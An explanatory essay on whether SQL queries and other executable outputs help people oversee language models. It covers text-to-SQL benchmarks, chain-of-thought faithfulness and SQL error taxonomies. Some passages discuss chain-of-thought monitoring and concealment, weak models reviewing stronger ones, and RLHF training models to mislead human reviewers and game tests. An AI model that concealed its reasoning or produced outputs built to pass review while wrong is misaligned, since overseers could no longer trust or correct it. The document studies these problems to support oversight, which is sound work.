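# Whether formal intermediate outputs make language model behaviour easier to oversee

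## What formal intermediate outputs are and why they might help an overseer

A formal intermediate output is a program, database query or logical statement that a language model writes and a machine then executes or checks. It comes between a person's request and the result they receive. A manager who asks a language model about last month's sales may get a figure straight from the model, with no calculation to examine. If the model writes a database query instead, a database engine runs it to compute the figure, and anyone with access can read, rerun or correct the query.

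This matters for oversight because a model's internal computation is very hard to read, while a query is a few lines of text with a fixed meaning. Making a model work through such outputs might therefore make its behaviour easier to follow for an overseer, the person or group responsible for noticing and correcting what the model does wrong. Researchers have tested this idea most closely in text-to-SQL, the translation of questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

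Software engineering has formal intermediate outputs similar to those in text-to-SQL. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) arranges the formal descriptions a model might write of a program's behaviour along a spectrum. Tests are the lightest, each giving a single input and its expected output. Code contracts are conditions that the computer checks whenever the program runs. Logical contracts go further, since a verifier can prove that they hold for every possible input. Domain-specific languages are at the far end, where a description is complete enough for a compiler to generate correct code from it.

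Lahiri is concerned with the "intent gap", meaning that a program can run without doing what its user wanted. Suppose a user asks for code that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of the repeated number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or remove every copy, giving 1, 3, 4. A model will pick one reading, and its code will run either way. A single test that states the expected list is enough to distinguish the two readings.

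### A small database and the SQL to query it

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Take a shop with three of them: `customers(id, name)`, `orders(id, customer_id, placed_on, status)` and `items(order_id, price)`.

| customers.id | name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana |
| 2 | Ben |
| 3 | Chloe |

| orders.id | customer_id | placed_on | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2026-03-02 | shipped |
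| 102 | 1 | 2026-03-09 | shipped |
| 103 | 2 | 2026-03-15 | shipped |
| 104 | 2 | 2026-04-01 | cancelled |

| items.order_id | price |
|---|---|
| 101 | 20 |
| 101 | 10 |
| 102 | 60 |
| 103 | 40 |
| 104 | 80 |

The column `customer_id` links each order to a customer, and `order_id` links each item to an order. One order can contain several items, as order 101 does.

In a query, `SELECT` names the columns to return, `FROM` names the table to read, and `WHERE` sets a condition that each row must meet:

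```sql
SELECT id, placed_on
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'shipped';
```

This returns orders 101, 102 and 103 with their dates. `JOIN` combines rows from two tables wherever a stated condition holds:

```sql
SELECT customers.name, orders.id
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id;
```

The result has four rows, two for Ana and two for Ben. Chloe has never ordered anything, so no row in `orders` matches hers and she does not appear.

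`GROUP BY` gathers rows that share a value, and an aggregate function then reduces each group to one number. `COUNT` counts the rows, `SUM` adds up a column and `AVG` takes its mean. The next query gives the total for each order:

```sql
SELECT order_id, SUM(price) AS total
FROM items
GROUP BY order_id;
```

The totals are 30, 60, 40 and 80. With these pieces a model can answer a question such as "How much does Ana spend on an average order?":

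```sql
SELECT AVG(total)
FROM (
  SELECT orders.id, SUM(items.price) AS total
  FROM orders
  JOIN customers ON customers.id = orders.customer_id
  JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.id
  WHERE customers.name = 'Ana'
  GROUP BY orders.id
) AS order_totals;
```

The query in brackets runs first and returns Ana's two order totals, 30 and 60. The outer query averages them and gets 45. The example adapts a question about a bookshop customer from a 2026 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, which describes training a model for this task.

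### From intent to result

The answer 45 is the last step in a chain that begins with an intent, which is what the person asking wants to know, whether or not the wording fully says it. The shop's manager may be deciding whether to offer Ana a discount. The manager puts the intent into a question, the model translates the question into a query, and the database engine runs the query to produce the result.

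Only the manager can directly check the first link, from intent to question. A colleague or a well-designed system can ask what the manager meant, but the intent is not recorded in a file that a machine could compare with the wording. Lahiri likewise argues that the user is the only authority on whether a program specification is correct.

A formal output gives a person something new to inspect at the step from question to query, because a reader who knows SQL can compare the two. Software can do some of the checking too. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) studied a commercial product that rejects any query that fails to run against the database's tables and columns, which catches misspelt columns and broken syntax before users see the query. It is harder to check whether a query that runs also answers the question. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification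 Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate task, in which a verifier receives a question and a candidate query and must accept or reject the query with no correct answer to consult.

The database engine alone turns the query into a result, by applying the rules of SQL. An overseer who doubts the figure can run the same query on the same data and compare. A person can also look at the result by itself, but 45 would seem a reasonable answer to many questions about Ana.

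### How researchers measure accuracy

To score a text-to-SQL system, researchers need questions with known answers. A benchmark provides a set of databases, questions about them and, for each question, a reference query (often called the gold query) that annotators wrote as the correct answer.

The simplest score compares the text of the two queries. This is too strict, because SQL allows many ways to write the same thing. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of two queries that list the same two `WHERE` conditions in opposite order. They return the same rows but fail a textual comparison.

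Most work now uses execution match instead, which counts a query as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query on a given database. Over N questions the score, execution accuracy, is

EX = (1/N) · Σ 1[ exec(Qₙ, Dₙ) = exec(Rₙ, Dₙ) ]

where Qₙ is the model's query for question n, Rₙ is the reference query, Dₙ is the database, and the bracket counts 1 when the two results agree and 0 when they differ. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes the procedure for the benchmark BIRD: run both queries, turn each output into an unordered set of rows, and count a match only if the sets are identical. The order of the rows makes no difference under this rule, and neither do repeated rows. Other implementations draw the line elsewhere. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, found that they differ in how they treat columns, row order and empty results, which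 makes scores from different papers harder to compare.

Execution match is weaker than equivalence. Equivalent queries return the same result on every possible database, whereas an execution match shows only that two queries agree on one. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParSEval* that a single fixed database can hide a difference that other data would expose.

Two benchmarks dominate the literature. For *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), 11 computer science students wrote 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases, which took about 1,000 hours. *Spider* uses different databases for training and testing, so a model cannot succeed by memorising the tables of one database. It also simplifies the task by leaving out vague questions and spelling out abbreviated column names. The best model of the time got 12.4% of the queries right on a clause-by-clause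 comparison.

BIRD is larger and has messier data. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, collected 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 databases totalling 33.4 gigabytes. Most of the databases came from public data repositories and kept their untidy values. Two annotators independently wrote SQL for each question. If their queries returned identical results, the pair went forward. Otherwise, experts discussed the difference until they agreed. Later audits still found many errors in the reference queries. Most published scores also depend on hints supplied with the questions, such as the fact that only accounts of type "OWNER" are eligible for loans.

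Li and colleagues report that people scored 92.96% on BIRD's hidden test questions with these hints and 72.37% without them. The people were data engineers and database students, according to BIRD's web page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. GPT-4, the strongest general model that Li and colleagues tried in 2023, scored 54.89% with the hints.

### Where accuracy stands

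Models have since closed most of that gap, though how much remains depends on who wrote the questions and who checked the reference queries. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-source model Kimi-K2.6 on about 2,500 training questions that SQL experts had checked and corrected, producing ReViSQL-K2.6. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (November 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that could explore a database with trial queries before giving a final one.

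| System | Questions | Execution accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with hints | BIRD hidden test | 92.96% | Li and colleagues |
| Agentar-Scale-SQL | BIRD hidden test | 81.67% | Dave and colleagues |
| ReViSQL-K2.6, one sample | 498 BIRD questions, reference queries corrected | 91.37% | Thinking Machines |
| ReViSQL-K2.6, sixteen samples | The same | 92.97% | Thinking Machines |
| ReViSQL-K2.6, sixteen samples | The same, with questions and hints also corrected | 94.2% | Zhu and colleagues |
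| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 348 BIRD questions, original reference queries | 79.50% (mean of three runs) | Memon and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 227 new questions on databases published after its training | 97.36% | Memon and colleagues |

With sixteen samples, ReViSQL-K2.6 writes sixteen queries for each question. The system runs them all, groups them by result and returns a query from the largest group. It scores 92.97%, which seems about as accurate as trained people on this kind of question. Its 0.01-point lead over the human figure is not meaningful, because a single answer out of 498 is worth 0.2 points and Zhu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 90.4% to 94.9%. The human figure also comes from a different set of BIRD questions, so they call it a proxy.

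The 97.36% figure is newer and higher, but Memon and colleagues say their new questions are easier than BIRD's. They wrote them because they suspected that the model had seen the public benchmarks, and it evidently had. Given only a question and the name of a database, Opus 5.5 reproduced between 48% and 92% of the reference queries word for word, depending on the benchmark. But recall doesn't seem to explain most of the agent's success. On the BIRD questions that their combined system passed to the agent, accuracy was 72.32% with the original table and column names and 72.88% after the researchers renamed all of them and reworded the questions. The strong score on databases that did not exist when the model was trained is further evidence that recall is not the main explanation.

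Models still score lower on harder databases. Spider 2.0, a successor to Spider, uses databases from business systems, which often have more than a thousand columns and need much longer queries. Zhu and colleagues trained a second model, based on Qwen3-235B, which scored 87.34% on the 498 corrected BIRD questions and 37.04% on 135 questions from Spider 2.0. The Spider 2.0 score was still higher than those of the five leading open-source BIRD systems they compared it with.

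### The case for inspection in six premises

Some answers will be wrong at any of these accuracy levels, and users need a way to tell which. Ipeirotis and Zheng argue for showing the query because a system that returns only an answer gives users no way to inspect errors, so they cannot work out how far to trust it. They argue that users can detect a mistake only by checking the SQL against the question, although checking does not make mistakes rarer. They call this work the "verification burden".

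Spelled out in full, the argument that a visible query gives an overseer real leverage has six premises.

1. The query determines the result, so anyone who sees the query sees what the system did. The figure of 45 for Ana came from the joins, the filter and the averaging in the SQL, applied to the shop's data. A model's explanation in prose of how it reached an answer carries no such guarantee, because the model could have written the same explanation for a figure that it obtained some other way.

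2. A wrong query differs from a right one in ways that a check can find. If the model joins the wrong columns or forgets a condition, the mistake has to show up somewhere, whether in the text of the query, in the result, or in what the query returns on other data.

3. The question has a definite meaning to judge the query by. Ben's two orders average 60, or 40 if the cancelled one does not count. Calling either answer wrong presupposes that the manager's question about Ben settled which orders to include.

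4. People can make that judgement reliably. A reviewer has to keep the question, the layout of the tables and the logic of the query in mind together, and has to notice a mismatch even when the result looks plausible. The relevant measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies as wrong.

5. Where software does the judging, its standard is sound. An automatic checker compares a query with something, perhaps a reference query or a second model's reading of the question, and any fault in that standard passes into the verdict. If the standard is good enough, an organisation could do without skilled human readers for much of the work.

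6. Checking is affordable at the volume the system produces. Memon and colleagues work out their costs for an organisation that asks ten thousand questions a day. Even at 97.36% accuracy, about 260 of the answers would be wrong every day, and someone or something would have to find them among the other 9,740.

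## What a visible query shows and what it leaves hidden

The case for inspecting queries starts from the claim that a query determines its result. This is true when a database engine runs the query, with minor exceptions such as queries that depend on today's date or take any ten rows without specifying an order.

Most current language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and a user can also ask for an explanation afterwards. Both are easier to read than SQL, but neither necessarily describes what produced the answer.

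### Written reasoning

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example from a school maths problem. John has 13 Lego sets and sells them for $15 each. He buys eight video games at $20 each and has $5 left. How many sets does he still have? The model's chain of thought worked out that 13 sets would bring in $195 and that John must have had $200 in total, and then gave the answer 0. Nothing in the chain leads to 0. (The right answer is 2, since John needed $165 and got it from 11 sets.)

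Their remedy was to have the model translate the question into a program with comments, which a deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs to get the answer. For example, suppose a car park has three cars and two more arrive. To find the total, the model writes one line setting the starting number to 3, another setting the arrivals to 2, and a third adding them. The interpreter returns 5. With Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, this method beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten sets of reasoning problems. Text-to-SQL has the same design, with the database engine as the solver.

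Lyu and colleagues call a chain "faithful" if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its answer. They distinguish this from faithfulness in text generation, which means that a text agrees with its source. Running the program ensures that the answer follows from the program, but not that the program matches the question. *Logic-LM* (2023), which applied the same split to logic puzzles, states that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

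The program can also contain false facts. To answer whether a pear would sink in water, Lyu and colleagues' model wrote into its program that a pear has a density of 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, and the solver returned the answer that it would float. If the model had written 1.6, the solver would have returned the opposite answer. Their main experiments also did not force the comments to match the code, so someone who reads only the comments is relying on unchecked prose.

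In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference it makes to run the intermediate output. They had 12 open-weight models write an intermediate structure and then give a decision that should follow from it by a fixed rule. In one task, the structure was a marking rubric for a chemistry answer, and the decision was the total score. In another, it was a table query that settled whether a statement about the table was true. The researchers then edited the structure and checked whether the decision changed to match.

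When the models worked out the decision themselves, they often ignored the edit. On three of the four tasks, the share of decisions that fitted the structure fell by about 18 to 23 percentage points when they had to fit after the edit as well as before it. On the table task, many decisions did not fit even before the edit. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, gave a verdict that matched its own query only 66% of the time. When a tool computed the decision instead, the drop was under 3 points for most combinations of model and task.

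Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to the difficulty of applying the rule without a tool. But on a code-tracing task, the more capable models seemed to bypass the edited trace and work out the answer from the code itself. None of the models was at the frontier, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. With current systems too, though, a visible query is evidence about a figure only if the system ran that query to get it, and a chat assistant can easily print both without running the query.

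Newer models write much longer chains of thought, which are informative but incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests in which researchers put an answer in the prompt and checked whether the chain of thought showed that the model had used it. It did so about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test that is closer to database work. The researchers gave models a hint about the user's preferences, such as their politics, in either the user's message or a tool's output, and then asked about a matter such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision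 to tailor the answer. In all 15 open-weight models, this share was lower when the hint came through a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). A model that explores a database also reads what it finds through tool outputs, so its written reasoning may be least complete about the material an overseer would want to trace.

It is also hard to tell from a chain of thought which steps mattered. For *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues restarted small Qwen models from each step of their reasoning, 50 times per step, and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model flagged a possible error of its own looked almost interchangeable, but only one affected the chance of reaching that answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the reasoning to pick out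 the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable.

Written reasoning is still useful to an overseer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. In the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that this may not hold if training changes or models are scaled up further. In 2026 OpenAI found that its current reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their chains of thought, even when told they are being monitored. That makes deliberate concealment less of a worry for now.

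An accurate record can still be of little use to the person or model reading it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers have to test accuracy and usefulness separately. In one of their studies, a jury of three OpenAI models judged analyses of possible security flaws. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, yet it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. An executed query is by construction an accurate record of the calculation, but this does not show that a reviewer will notice its errors.

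### Explanations after the fact

Explanations that a model gives to its users have a similar mix of real information and error. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models to make judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

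(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

It ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also did better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. This is evidence against the view in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, but doesn't refute it.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all the predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

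The manager can replace Ana's name with Ben's in the query and run it, instead of having to predict what it would return for Ben. The result is 60, which also shows that the query counts Ben's cancelled order.

### What the query leaves out

Anyone who reads SQL can see that the query for Ana has no condition on `status`, but not whether the model decided that cancelled orders should count or never considered them. The reason for a choice, if it is recorded anywhere, is in the chain of thought, with all the gaps just described. An overseer who wants to know both what the system calculated and why therefore needs both records, and should trust them to different degrees.

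A visible query also leaves out the alternatives. A user who sees only the query that ReViSQL-K2.6 returns cannot tell whether all sixteen of its samples agreed or only six. Similarly, the final SQL from Memon and colleagues' agent does not show what the agent learned from its trial queries. An organisation can log all of this, but its overseers would then have more to read.

A query also relies on names whose meaning is defined elsewhere. Nothing in the SQL shows whether `price` includes tax or whether it is the price before a discount. Views make this harder. A view is a saved query that other queries can use as if it were a table. Suppose the shop had a view called `order_totals` that left out cancelled orders:

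```sql
SELECT AVG(total)
FROM order_totals
WHERE name = 'Ben';
```

This query returns 40 instead of 60 because of how the view is defined, and the reader may never open that definition. The query is much easier to read than the version with joins, but only because some of the logic has moved into the view. In *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era*, Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in software for charts and dashboards. Most of this software assumes that the data arrive as a single table or view, and they warn that hiding the underlying joins introduces subtle semantic errors, which leave a query valid but make it answer a different question.

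The query also doesn't show whether the data are correct. If a shop assistant had entered Ana's 60 item twice, her second order would total 120 and her average would be 75, even though the query would still be correct.

Finally, many users will read a sentence, which a model may have written, instead of the returned table. If the manager asks about Chloe, who has no orders, the query returns `NULL`, SQL's marker for a missing value. A model could report this as "Chloe spends 0 on an average order", which wrongly implies that she has placed orders. A simple remedy is to show the returned table next to the sentence.

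### What software can enforce

Some properties of a query do not depend on anyone reading it. A database administrator can give the model an account with permission to read three tables and do nothing else:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON customers, orders, items TO shop_assistant;
```

If the model writes a query that deletes an order or reads a table of salaries, and the account lacks permission to do so, the engine refuses to run it. The software that passes queries to the engine can also cap the number of rows returned or stop a query that takes too long. These guarantees are much firmer than an instruction in a prompt. Winninger (2026) argues in *Steerability via constraints* that a coding agent may not follow its prompt, but a tool that checks code before it runs can reject whatever breaks a rule.

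For some risks that is most of what an overseer needs. A model with read-only access cannot corrupt the shop's records, however badly it misunderstands a question. But now take the manager's original question, how much Ana spends on an average order, and this query:

```sql
SELECT AVG(items.price)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON customers.id = orders.customer_id
JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.id
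WHERE customers.name = 'Ana';
```

The query only reads data, uses only the three permitted tables and returns a single row, but it gives the wrong answer. It averages the prices of Ana's three items, 20, 10 and 60, and gets 30, when her average order is 45. The result looks ordinary, and one of Ana's orders did come to 30.

No permission or row limit could have stopped this query, because those rules restrict what a query touches and how much it returns. To reject it, software would need information showing that the manager meant orders, not items. The shop could write down a definition of average order value and require every query to use it. That would prevent this mistake, but someone would still have to decide whether the person asking a given question wanted that value.

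### Whether constraints help a weaker reviewer

Restrictions might still help indirectly by making the remaining mistakes easier to see. Winninger argues that this could let a weak but trusted model oversee a stronger one. If the stronger model must write in a tightly restricted form, the weaker model can check the output against stated rules one at a time instead of having to understand arbitrary code.

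To test this, Winninger built a Python program of about 500 lines in two versions that behaved identically. The plain version had few restrictions. The constrained version had precise types, data structures that code could not alter after creating them, and automatic checks while the program ran. Rules that types cannot express appeared next to the code they governed in the constrained version, and in separate files in the plain one. Claude Opus 4.6 then inserted 11 faults that Winninger had specified by hand, none of which the program's tests caught. Gemma 4 e4b, a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, reviewed the code one function at a time. In half of the conditions, it also received the output of a lookup tool that describes the other code a function uses.

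| Program | Lookup tool | Faults caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 6 of 11 | 100% |
| Plain | Yes | 9 of 11 | 100% |
| Constrained | No | 9 of 11 | 88.9% |
| Constrained | Yes | 10 of 11 | 95.7% |

Precision, the share of the reviewer's warnings that were correct, fell in the constrained version because the reviewer sometimes reported nonexistent violations of the rules it could now see.

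One of the faults shows how the constraints helped. A function was supposed to group test scores by category, but it started a new group whenever the category changed from one score to the next. The test data was already sorted by category, so the tests passed. In the constrained version, a note beside the function stated that scores could come in any order and that each category should appear exactly once. The reviewer found the fault in that version but missed it in the plain one, although the faulty code was the same in both.

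Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, and it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Winninger argues for. Without the lookup tool, the reviewer caught three more faults in the constrained version than in the plain one, and all three violated rules spelled out in the notes. The benefit may therefore have come mainly from showing the reviewer a written rule, with the types and automatic checks adding little. Winninger concedes that the design does not separate the two. Results also depended heavily on the reviewer's instructions. In an earlier trial with eight faults and a single pass over each function, the reviewer caught five in the plain version without the tool and only four in the constrained version with it. The stronger model was not trying to hide anything of its own, so the experiment did not test Winninger's claim that a restricted form makes deliberate concealment harder.

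For SQL, the finding suggests attaching short written definitions to a query. If the query for Ana came with the note "an average order is the mean of order totals, with one row per order", a reader could spot the mistake in `AVG(items.price)` by comparing two adjacent lines. The note would have to be correct, though, and a model that misread the question could write a note that matches its misreading.

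### Programs trained to win approval

All of this assumes that reviewers notice wrong programs often enough, and training could make those programs harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters miss certain mistakes, training can favour outputs that contain them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people judging programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after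 training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs.

After the model's training, the share of its programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely rose. The students were wrong in 45.7% of their judgements, up from 31.3%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs they caught fell by 18.3 points. The trained model wrote less readable programs and made fewer of the common errors that people look for.

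This result is now disputed. In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found what they describe as major bugs in the study's code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, though they acknowledge in a longer version of the critique that they have only partial evidence that fixing the bugs overturns the findings. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence for how large the effect is in ordinary training.

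The mechanism is less controversial. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, notes that whenever a wrong solution passes the tests, the reward reinforces the wrong behaviour. A text-to-SQL model rewarded for execution match has the same problem, since a wrong query can return the right result on one database. In both cases, how serious this is depends on how much the check misses, whether a person or a machine does the checking.

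Developers have a similar concern about written reasoning. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, recommends that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal. Such training could improve the text while the computation behind it stays the same. An executed program, by contrast, is the computation that produces its result. Training can make a wrong program more convincing, but running it on more inputs can still expose the fault. Wen and colleagues could tell which programs were wrong only because they ran each one against a fuller set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, while the students had typically tried two or three.

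## How errors in generated SQL are classified

The argument for inspection also requires wrong queries to differ from right ones in ways a check can find. Whether they do depends on how queries go wrong, which researchers have studied by classifying thousands of faulty ones.

*NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides semantic errors into nine categories with 31 subcategories. Two PhD students first checked BIRD's reference queries and removed faulty or ambiguous items. The researchers then ran several text-to-SQL systems on the remaining questions, including one built on GPT-4o, and compared each result with the reference result. For every wrong query that ran, the students labelled the types of error it contained. The collection has 2,018 queries, 1,019 correct and 999 wrong.

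### Nine categories of semantic error

The shop's three tables are enough to show the main types. Every query below runs without an error message.

| Error | Question | Wrong query | Right query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong column | Which orders contain an item over 50? | `SELECT price FROM items WHERE price > 50` gives 60, 80 | `SELECT order_id FROM items WHERE price > 50` gives 102, 104 |
| Wrong table | How many orders are there? | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM items` gives 5 | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders` gives 4 |
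| Wrong join type | What orders does each customer have, including customers with none? | `SELECT name, orders.id FROM customers JOIN orders ON customer_id = customers.id` gives 4 rows | `SELECT name, orders.id FROM customers LEFT JOIN orders ON customer_id = customers.id` gives 5 rows |
| Wrong stored value | How many cancelled orders are there? | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'canceled'` gives 0 | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled'` gives 1 |
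| Wrong operator | How many items cost at least 40? | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM items WHERE price > 40` gives 2 | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM items WHERE price >= 40` gives 3 |
| Missing explicit condition | How many shipped orders date from after 10 March? | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE placed_on > '2026-03-10'` gives 2 | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE placed_on > '2026-03-10' AND status = 'shipped'` gives 1 |
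| Missing implied condition | What are our total sales? | `SELECT SUM(price) FROM items` gives 210 | `SELECT SUM(price) FROM items JOIN orders ON orders.id = order_id WHERE status <> 'cancelled'` gives 130 |
| Wrong aggregation | What does an average order come to, cancelled ones included? | `SELECT AVG(price) FROM items` gives 42 | `SELECT 1.0 * SUM(price) / COUNT(DISTINCT order_id) FROM items` gives 52.5 |

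Liu and colleagues call the first of these an attribute-related error ("attribute" is another word for column). A query can also leave out a column that the question asks for, or add an unnecessary one.

Table-related errors cover wrong, missing and unnecessary tables, as well as joins of the wrong type or with the wrong condition. `LEFT JOIN` keeps every row of the first table, even those with no match in the second, so Chloe appears with an empty order number, while a plain `JOIN` leaves her out. If the model wrote the condition `ON orders.id = customers.id`, the engine would compare order numbers with customer numbers and find no matches.

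Value-related errors are mismatches between the values in a query and those stored in the database. For example, a query might use the American spelling "canceled" when the shop's records use the British "cancelled", or write a date as '01/01/23' when the database stores it as '2023-01-01'.

Operator-related errors include wrong comparisons, like the one in the table, and wrong logic between conditions. SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so a model that wants the shipped orders from Ana or Ben will also get Ben's cancelled order if it writes:

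```sql
WHERE status = 'shipped' AND customer_id = 1 OR customer_id = 2
```

A condition normally has a column, an operator and a value. The annotators counted a condition as mismatched only if at least two of the three were wrong. Condition-related errors also include conditions that the question didn't require, and missing ones. A missing condition is explicit if it appears in the question, like "shipped" in the table, and implied if the asker takes it for granted. The manager who asks for total sales doesn't mention cancelled orders, but presumably doesn't want to count them.

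Function-related errors have seven subcategories, from aggregates such as `AVG` to functions that handle dates, rounding or text. The wrong query in the last row averages item prices instead of order totals, as the earlier query for Ana did. The correct query divides the total of all prices by the number of orders, using `DISTINCT` to count order 101 only once.

Clause-related errors are missing or unnecessary instructions to group rows (`GROUP BY`), sort them (`ORDER BY`) or filter groups after aggregation (`HAVING`). Subquery-related errors occur when a query inside another query is missing, unsuitable or only part of what the question needs. The ninth category covers misuse of `DISTINCT`, sorting in the wrong direction, and queries so far from the question that an annotator would have to rewrite them.

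### Sorting by clause, symptom or cause

These categories mostly follow the parts of a query, which helps people editing a query find the error. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) object that an error's location does not explain its cause or provide a symptom that software can detect. They spent about 840 person-hours studying 4,602 wrong queries that four systems had produced with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Their scheme has 27 types of error in seven categories. An earlier version had 29 types, the number that *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) cites.

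Five of the categories differ in what a checker needs to know to see the fault:

- Syntax errors break the rules of SQL, so the engine cannot read the query.
- Schema errors refer to tables or columns that do not exist, or refer to them wrongly.
- Logic errors are visible in the query alone.
- Convention errors become visible once the checker also knows how the database is organised.
- Semantic errors become visible only in comparison with the question.

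The other two categories hold cases where the benchmark was at fault and errors that fit nowhere else.

Without the `1.0 *`, the query for the average order would contain a logic error, because the database engine SQLite would divide one whole number by another and return 52 instead of 52.5. A query for the fastest racing driver contained a convention error. The database stored lap speeds as text, and text comparison starts with the first character, so the query ranked 91.610 above 257.320. A program could flag either mistake without using the question.

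On BIRD, 26.0% of the errors were of the four kinds that a checker can recognise without seeing the question, and some of those stop the query from running. Another 36.1% were semantic errors. Most of the rest were in queries so wrong that Shen and colleagues could not say which edits would repair them. For semantic errors, they suggest watching for empty results and `NULL`, because a wrong condition often filters out all the valid data. For example, if the manager asked for cancelled orders and the query looked for "canceled", it would return an empty list, which would be reason enough to check the query.

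In *ErrorLLM*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed categories that a model could learn, because they were training a 7-billion-parameter model to name the errors in a query using 12 types. To get enough examples, they altered correct queries by rule, for instance by changing the stored value "Completed" to "Complete". Reversing this rule gives a detector that flags any value absent from its column. They also had a language model label real mistakes that no single rule could explain. When the trained model finds several errors, the system puts structural ones, such as missing tables, first in the list for repair because they may have caused the others. None of the 12 types covers errors in operators or subqueries, so the model could not identify them when Hong and colleagues tested it on the *NL2SQL-BUGs* collection.

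The next table places some mistakes on the shop's database according to each scheme's definitions.

| Mistake | *NL2SQL-BUGs* | Shen and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "canceled" for "cancelled" | Value | Convention: value not allowed in the column | Value |
| No brackets around an `OR` | Operator | Semantic: improper condition | Condition |
| Join on `orders.id = customers.id` | Table: join condition | Convention: comparing unrelated columns | No matching type |
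| Averaging items instead of orders | Function: aggregate | Semantic: aggregation structure | Function |
| Stated condition left out | Condition: explicit, missing | Semantic: improper condition | Condition missing |

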